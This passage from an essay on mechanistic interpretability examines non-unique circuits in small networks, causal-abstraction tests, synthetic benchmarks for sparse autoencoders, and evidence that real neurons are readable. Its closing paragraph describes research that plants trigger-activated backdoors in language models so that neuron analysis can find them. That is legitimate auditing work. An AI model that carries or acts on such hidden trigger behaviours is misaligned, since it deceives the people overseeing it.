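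The counts for exclusive-or partly reflect how easy the test is. With only four inputs, a circuit that answered at random would get them all right one time in 16, so some of the 85 circuits may be perfect by luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the MNIST circuits, which have to reproduce the network's answers on many images. The problem also occurs outside MLPs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found nearly separate circuits for one task in the language model GPT-2.

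### When several circuits arise

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* left open which networks are most likely to have several explanations. A 2026 workshop study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, trained small MLPs on Boolean tasks while varying the architecture and training. Wider hidden layers again produced significantly more equivalent circuits.

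The study also tried methods that encourage sparsity, including a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, but these were only weakly linked to uniqueness. This is a little surprising, because removing the redundant pair from the four-neuron network lowers the penalty. The network's absolute weights add up to 13, ignoring the bias. Keeping only neurons 3 and 4 and doubling their output weights gives the same outputs with a total of 8. In practice, training may leave many weights tiny but not exactly 0, and deleting any one of them makes a new circuit that works just as well.

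Task complexity strongly predicted how many circuits a network had. On simpler tasks, the networks used a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. A network with many circuits therefore doesn't necessarily have many mechanisms. Many of the circuits could be the same pathway with different unimportant connections attached.

### Searching for a tie-breaker

A 2026 series of posts, *Which Circuit is it?*, tries to choose between the candidates. The experimenters trained tiny MLPs on exclusive-or and other logic gates and enumerated all the circuits. They again found several perfect circuits for exclusive-or, many of which were not contained in one another. Looking for the circuit with the fewest connections didn't identify a single one, because different circuits tied.

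Next, they compared the circuits on inputs other than the four that define the gate. They added noise to the inputs and stretched them, for instance from (0, 1) to (0, 10), which should still give 1. The results depended on how they had trained the full network. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the training inputs, the two leading circuits, 34 and 44, remained practically tied.

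With almost no training noise, the circuits differed more, but which did better depended on the test. Circuit 44 was more robust to noise than circuit 47 but did worse on unfamiliar inputs. Under some noise, certain circuits even gave more correct answers than the full network. Training without noise uses only four points, so the network's behaviour elsewhere depends largely on chance in the training run. The experimenters tentatively suggest that these comparisons are reliable only if the full network closely follows the planted rule beyond those points.

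The four-neuron network shows a similar reversal. For the stretched input (0, 10), the full network outputs 2, which we read as 1. The two-case circuit (neurons 3 and 4) alone outputs 10, which gives the same reading, but the subtraction circuit (neurons 1 and 2) alone outputs −8, which does not. For (½, ½), halfway between the corners, the full network and the subtraction circuit both output 1, but the two-case circuit outputs 0. The tests therefore favour different circuits. Since the full network contains both, neither test identifies one as the "true" circuit.

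The third post changed the activity of individual neurons instead of the inputs. When the experimenters changed neurons inside the circuit by normal amounts, circuit 34's output followed the full network's slightly more closely than circuit 44's did. Very large changes inside the circuit were uninformative because most circuits passed. The experimenters think most passed because the neurons' tanh function levels off at extreme values.

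If a circuit explains the behaviour, changes outside the circuit should not affect that behaviour. Both leading circuits passed this test for changes of normal size, but every circuit failed it for very large ones. That failure is hard to interpret because no ordinary input produces such extreme activity. Circuit 34 had the best average across the four tests, but the experimenters considered its lead too small to be conclusive.

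In the fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, they treated the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. They exchanged activity between runs on two different inputs and measured four properties:

- sufficiency: whether the circuit's original activity restores the original answer
- necessity: whether replacing the circuit's activity destroys the answer
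- completeness: whether the rest of the network fails to restore the answer without the circuit
- independence: whether the answer survives when the rest of the network changes

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only Circuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence, so the effect of the neurons outside each circuit distinguished the candidates.

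This is the clearest result in the series, but it identifies only a set of neurons. Circuit 34 has several versions that connect the same neurons differently, and they all scored the same. The tests also may not single out one explanation in another network. In the four-neuron network, neurons 1 and 2 together add 1 to the output when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neurons 3 and 4 together do the same. Exchanging the activity of either pair as a whole has the same effect on the output, so all four scores must tie.

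### Prediction and control without uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique. People who want to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that lets them do so. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise argues that what makes an explanation good depends on the interpreter's goals.

Either pair of neurons in the example is good enough to predict the answers to the four planted inputs. But the planted rule also predicts those answers, without anyone having to look inside the network. An explanation of the internal workings would be more valuable if it predicted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and the two pairs disagree on two such inputs, (½, ½) and (0, 10).

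Controlling the network is a harder test of an explanation. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the network from computing exclusive-or and has read that neurons 1 and 2 are responsible. Deleting them lowers the output from 2 to 1 on two of the four inputs, but 1 is still above ½, so all four answers stay the same. To stop the computation, the engineer needs to know about both pairs of neurons.

The pragmatic reply is therefore right that some uses don't need a unique explanation, but an explanation that is good enough for predicting a network's behavior can fail completely for controlling it. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to understand the network, and Méloux and colleagues accept that non-identifiability is a problem for that purpose.

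### Stricter causal criteria

Another reply is that the criteria are too permissive, because many candidate explanations have only had to reproduce outputs. Geiger and colleagues require more. In their account, which is based on the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if there is a translation between the two under which interventions have matching effects.

Interventions rule out some of the candidate explanations in the exclusive-or example. For the circuit of neurons 1 and 2, the output gates "neuron 1 AND NOT neuron 2" and "neuron 1 XOR neuron 2" both match the circuit's output on the ordinary inputs. We can tell them apart with an interchange intervention, running the circuit on (0, 0) but giving neuron 2 the activity it has on (1, 1). Only neuron 2 is then active, and the output is −2, which we read as 0. This is what AND NOT predicts, whereas XOR predicts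 1.

In the full four-neuron network, if we assign the step x₁ OR x₂ to neuron 1, the subtraction formula and the network agree on 14 of the 16 possible swaps. They disagree when the network runs on (0, 1) or (1, 0) and neuron 1 is given the activity it has on (0, 0), because neuron 3 or 4 keeps the network's answer at 1. If we instead assign the OR step to neurons 1, 3 and 4 together, every swap agrees with the formula, including swaps of both steps at once. These three neurons contribute a total of 2 whenever at least one input is 1, and neuron 2 subtracts 2 when both inputs are 1.

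The two-case formula can't pass the test if its steps have to correspond to whole neurons. Neuron 1 responds equally to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it doesn't correspond to either case alone, and leaving it out keeps the answer at 1 when it should change. Under this requirement, the subtraction formula is the better explanation.

However, many interpretability methods look for directions in a layer's activity instead of whole neurons. Let u be 1 when only x₁ is 1, v be 1 when only x₂ is 1, and w be 1 when both are. For the four planted inputs, the activity of neurons 1 to 4 is

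u·(1, 0, 1, 0) + v·(1, 0, 0, 1) + w·(2, 1, 0, 0)

Each unit of u or v adds 2 to the output, while w adds nothing because the contributions of neurons 1 and 2 cancel. If we swap activity along the directions for u and v, the output always matches the two-case formula. Both algorithms now have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on the same network.

The result therefore depends on which translations the researcher allows. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for the mapping may admit too many claims about what a system represents. Requiring whole neurons would single out one explanation here, but it would also exclude the correct explanation of a network in superposition.

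### One computation at several levels

Some of the competing explanations may be equivalent. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four binary inputs. One gate checks whether x₁ and x₂ are equal, a second checks whether x₃ and x₄ are equal, and the output is 1 if the two checks give the same result. We can also describe this system using the first check's result and the final answer as the intermediate variables, with the output copying the final answer. Given either pair of intermediate variables, we can calculate the other. If a recovery score compared lists of intermediate variables, one description would count as wrong, although both describe the same system.

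Allowing for such translations greatly reduces the number of explanations in simple cases. Most of the eight interpretations of neurons 1 and 2 differ only in whether high activity means true or false. If we treat those as equivalent, two remain. The interchange intervention on (0, 0) eliminates one of them, leaving the subtraction formula as the circuit's only explanation. The published average of 536 interpretations per circuit might also shrink considerably under the same treatment, but we cannot tell from the average by how much.

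The same may be true of circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in a copying task were and extracted circuits from language models under each condition. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's inputs, and swapping their internal activity gave no reliable sign that they computed different things. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on two planted rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised answers. In six of these transformers, deleting components had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the tests detected the difference.

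This reply does not reconcile the subtraction and two-case formulas. The subtraction formula has the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but different ones for (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the two-case formula has different values for the first pair and the same values for the second. We can't calculate either formula's values from the other's, so neither formula is a simplified version of the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. The two formulas appear to fail this test too, because neurons 1 and 2 alone implement only the subtraction formula, and neurons 3 and 4 alone implement only the two-case formula.

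We could explain the network at a higher level, where the difference disappears. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) argues that mechanistic interpretability works at the wrong level because it treats low-level components as the variables of the explanation. Mechanistic interpretability then runs into overdetermination, where several components are each enough to produce the effect, as both pairs are here. The paper also describes a standard from computational mechanics, under which the valid explanation keeps only the information needed to predict what the system will do.

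For the four planted inputs, that information is a single bit, whether exactly one input is 1. The explanation is now unique, but it only repeats the planted rule and leaves out how the network computes it. A lower level doesn't help much, because u, v and w together only record which of the four inputs the network received. Scoring a method on recovering the algorithm requires a level between these two, where the four-neuron network has two correct answers. The answer key should accept both formulas but give full marks for completeness only to a report that mentions both pairs of neurons.

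## From planted data to real networks

Most people who test a method on a small planted network want to use it on a large network trained on natural data. They usually reason that a method that fails on an easy case can't be trusted on a hard one, but that success on the easy case proves little.

### What failure and success imply

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed on the assumption that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activity and adds the directions together. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and the synthetic activity in SynthSAEBench satisfies it exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if an SAE can't find the directions there, nobody should expect it to find them in a language model, where the hypothesis may hold only roughly.

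To infer from a method's failure on a planted network that it will fail on a real one, we must also assume that whatever caused the failure is present in the real network. Inferring success requires a much stronger assumption, that the test included every difficulty the real network presents. Some difficulties clearly occur in both kinds of network. For example, the problem of multiple circuits appeared in the exclusive-or networks and again in a network trained on MNIST.

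The main objection is that a toy case may lack a property of real networks that the method relies on, which would make the toy case harder than the real one. For example, on the XAI-Units task where some inputs cancel others, integrated gradients did much worse on the hand-built network than on the trained one, which probably spread the cancellation over several neurons. Judging the method by the hand-built network alone would have underestimated how well it worked on the trained one.

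An example with invented numbers illustrates why this objection matters. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on real networks, and the toy test is passed by 95% of methods that work there and 60% of methods that don't. If the method fails the test, its chance of working on real networks falls to 11%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to 61%. Now suppose the toy case lacks something that good methods need, so that only 60% of them pass. The test then provides no evidence, because the chance stays at 50% whether the method passes or fails.

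A researcher who wants to draw a conclusion from a method's failure should therefore find the cause. One way is to remove the suspected cause from the generator and check whether the method now works. The researcher then has to look for the same cause in real networks.

### Differences that matter

Depth is the most obvious difference. Large language models have dozens of layers, but in the small networks, two or three hidden layers were enough to make most of the secret strings unrecoverable when training included near misses.

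Real networks also represent far more features, but this doesn't make every part of the problem harder. Among N random directions in D dimensions, the highest cosine similarity between one direction and any other is typically about

√(2 ln N / D)

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, for which the formula gives an overlap of 0.16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's exact calculation gives about 0.15. (They print the formula without the 2, which gives 0.11 and doesn't match their own figures.) A billion features in about 2,000 dimensions would overlap to a similar degree, and ten trillion in 6,000 dimensions would overlap less. In this respect the benchmark is harder than a wide modern language model, so a method that fails on the benchmark because of overlap might not fail on the model.

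In natural data, features also occur together, and many are special cases of others. For example, every golden retriever is a dog. An SAE trained to activate few latents at a time can use one fewer on golden retrievers by including "dog" in its golden retriever latent. Its "dog" latent then stays off for golden retrievers, which is known as feature absorption. Training on data with independent planted features does not reward absorption.

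Real networks may use features that no person has named, and this is the hardest difference to reproduce in planted data. A generator contains only the kinds of structure its author thought of, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the missing "unknown unknowns" the most important limitation of their benchmark. Unnamed features also make results harder to judge. A planted test has an answer key that lists every feature, but someone checking results from a language model may dismiss a real but unfamiliar feature as noise.

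### Recovery on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench includes correlation and hierarchy among its features. For each example, the generator chooses which features are active, gives each a random strength, and adds up their directions. The most common features are active in up to 40% of examples and the rarest in about 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active per example. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be active together.

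Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on this activity. They gave each SAE 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect the same to be true of SAEs for language models. They treated each latent as a detector for the planted feature it matched best and calculated its F1 score. The best design, Matryoshka, is trained to reconstruct the activity from its first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents alone, as well as from all 4,096. Its average F1 peaked at about 0.88.

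Logistic regression classifiers trained with the planted labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear method trained on labels can therefore detect these features even though their directions overlap. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, since the researchers tuned a threshold for each one but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero.

An SAE with this few latents can still have an F1 of 1, as the perfect SAE that Chanin used as a positive control does by construction. But training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than recovery of the planted features, and an SAE with too few latents can reconstruct more of the activity by mixing several features in one latent.

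The evidence that these failures resemble those in language models consists of several matching patterns:

- Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor latents.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK, two leading designs, performed almost equally well.
- Every design did worse than classifiers trained with labels.
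- Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso overstate slightly when they conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to real language models. The patterns concern which designs do better, and two kinds of data can produce the same ranking for different reasons. The ranking mostly survived when they changed the correlations, the depth of the trees and how often features were active, so it probably isn't specific to one configuration. But when the strength of each feature varied widely, the simplest design, which penalises the total activity of the latents, matched the planted directions best.

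When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions in the benchmark, so that the directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activity better but recovered the features less well, because it exploited accidental overlaps. In a language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction.

They also argue that the SAEs are the bottleneck, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs have problems even when the hypothesis is true, but synthetic data can't show whether the hypothesis is true of language models. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports evidence against it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at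 each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together.

In SynthSAEBench, a larger multiple of a direction means only more of the same feature, and a sum of two directions means that both features are present. Hewitt's vectors break both rules, but Hewitt optimised them to do so, and the directions that a model normally uses may follow the rules more closely.

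### Tuning on a known answer

Researchers who know which features were planted can tune a method in ways that are impossible on a real network. Some of the improvement from tuning can be luck. If 20 equally good settings each recover 50% of the planted features on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, the best of the 20 runs will typically score about 59%.

Repeating the test on fresh data can reveal this kind of luck, but not whether a setting scores well because it suits the generator. For instance, a researcher who knows that 34 features are active at a time can allow a similar number of active latents. The high score will hold up on new data from the same generator but may disappear on data with a different number of active features. It is better to tune on one generator and report the score on another with different frequencies, correlations and hierarchy.

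Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some JumpReLU settings for the synthetic data. They also developed a new training loss for Matryoshka SAEs, which helped most when few latents were active. The peak F1 of 0.88 is the best result across a range of limits on how many latents could be active, and finding that peak requires knowing the planted features.

This tuning strengthens the argument from failure, since the SAEs fell short even with help they wouldn't have on a language model. It is more of a problem for comparisons between designs, because the designs didn't all receive the same help.

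### Hierarchical data from percolation

SynthSAEBench produces activity from a formula, without training a network on any task. Brill and Carlson (*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, 2026) instead put the hierarchy into the data and trained an MLP to predict the labels. Percolation theory describes the clusters formed by randomly filled points on a grid. At a critical density, there are many small clusters and a few enormous ones. The theory fixes properties such as the distribution of cluster sizes, so the researchers have fewer settings to choose.

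To build a cluster, the generator starts with separate points and joins groups of them, two at a time. Each join creates a latent variable shared by every point in the new group. (These latent variables belong to the data and are unrelated to the latents of an SAE.) Suppose we join points A and B, creating the variable p, then join C and D, creating q, and finally join the two pairs, creating r. Each point also has a variable of its own. All the variables get random values, and the label of A is

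(r + p + a) / √3

where a is A's own variable. B has the same r and p, while C and D share only r with A. The variable r is at depth 0, p and q are at depth 1, and the points' own variables are at depth 2. The generator places directly linked points close together in a space of 100 dimensions, so a point's position gives the network information about its variables.

The actual trees are far deeper. One dataset was a single cluster of 200,000 points, and the theory predicts that an average point in it takes part in about 560 joins. The other began with 2 million points in clusters of many sizes, and Brill and Carlson removed clusters with fewer than 500 points.

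The MLP explained 94% of the variation in the labels for the single cluster and 88% for the many clusters. A linear model explained 51% and 39%. Copying the label of the nearest other point explained 94% and 86% and requires no knowledge of the tree, so the MLP's accuracy doesn't show that it represents the latent variables.

Brill and Carlson looked for them by training linear probes, which are regressions that predict a latent variable's value from the network's activity. They used a separate probe for every fifth depth from 0 to 200. Probes on the MLP's activity consistently had lower errors than probes on the raw inputs.

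Depth predicted a probe's error poorly. The error showed no power-law trend with depth, and it fell beyond depth 100 only because the few largest clusters alone have variables that deep. The number of points that share a variable, divided by the square root of the cluster's size, was a better predictor. This measures roughly how much the variable matters to the total prediction error. Probes recovered the more important variables more accurately, but their advantage over probes on the raw inputs was smaller for these variables. Brill and Carlson suggest that this is because a point's position already reveals the coarse divisions of a cluster, which leaves the network less to compute.

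The errors were also very similar in all three blocks of the MLP. The probes showed no sign that the network adds up the tree level by level, which someone who knew the generator might expect it to do.

The hidden layers contain over ten times as many numbers as the raw input, which can make linear prediction easier even if the network is untrained. An untrained MLP of the same size would be a better control than the raw input. Brill and Carlson describe the probes as a proof of concept and note that interventions are needed to test specific hypotheses. To test whether the data produce problems seen in language models, such as absorption, they suggest checking for them in SAEs trained on such a network.

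### Readable neurons in real models

Many of the planted tests described earlier assume that features share neurons. Several studies from late 2026 suggest that in many real models, most neurons may represent one feature each. If so, a method that reads neurons one at a time could fail on a toy network with shared neurons and still work on a language model.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisited InceptionV1, an image network in which early interpretability researchers had found many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture but kept the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

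Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and didn't combine unrelated ones. In the toy model of superposition, features are independent numbers, so no broader feature can stand in for several of them. A toy network too small to represent every feature separately can only drop features or make them overlap. This is plausibly a case where a toy model lacks something real networks rely on.

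For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata considered each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These judgements can't be checked against a known answer. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which could be judged as one job or several. The 90% figure also depends on how much weak activity the judge considers. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and treats the figure as a rough guide.

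The companion paper relies less on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. They used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and then tested them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely involves the neuron's topic. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

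Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert groups increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss increase to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons is too large to read, even if each neuron is readable.

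Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from how a mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens into groups. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead. This result may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the sorting depends much less on the token's identity.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what neurons output as well as what activates them. In a transformer, each MLP neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activity and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other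 layers.

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. A person who looked only at the inputs would probably say the neuron mixes unrelated topics, but its output has one clear meaning.

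The two studies count different things, so the 1% figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread out across neurons. To make a model misremember a fact, they usually had to alter many neurons. Most of these stood for concepts related to the fact, so the parts are readable even though no single neuron holds the whole fact. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that neurons describe a model's circuits as sparsely as SAE features do.

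These findings are compatible with superposition in real networks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The toy model of superposition fits this view better than its usual description suggests, because its narrow hidden layer has no ReLU and so resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Even if neurons were readable, other problems would remain, such as the harmful connections that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found in a trained transformer.

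On this evidence, a failure to read individual neurons in a crowded toy network is only a weak reason to expect the same failure in a language model's MLP layers. This objection applies less to SynthSAEBench, because its 768-dimensional activations imitate the residual stream.

Researchers can also plant behaviours in a real model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied language models given extra training to add known behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only in response to a trigger. They compared each neuron before and after this training to look for the ones responsible, and they report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Researchers know the right answer only for the added behaviours, but the rest of the network has the depth, correlations and unnamed features that synthetic data lack.
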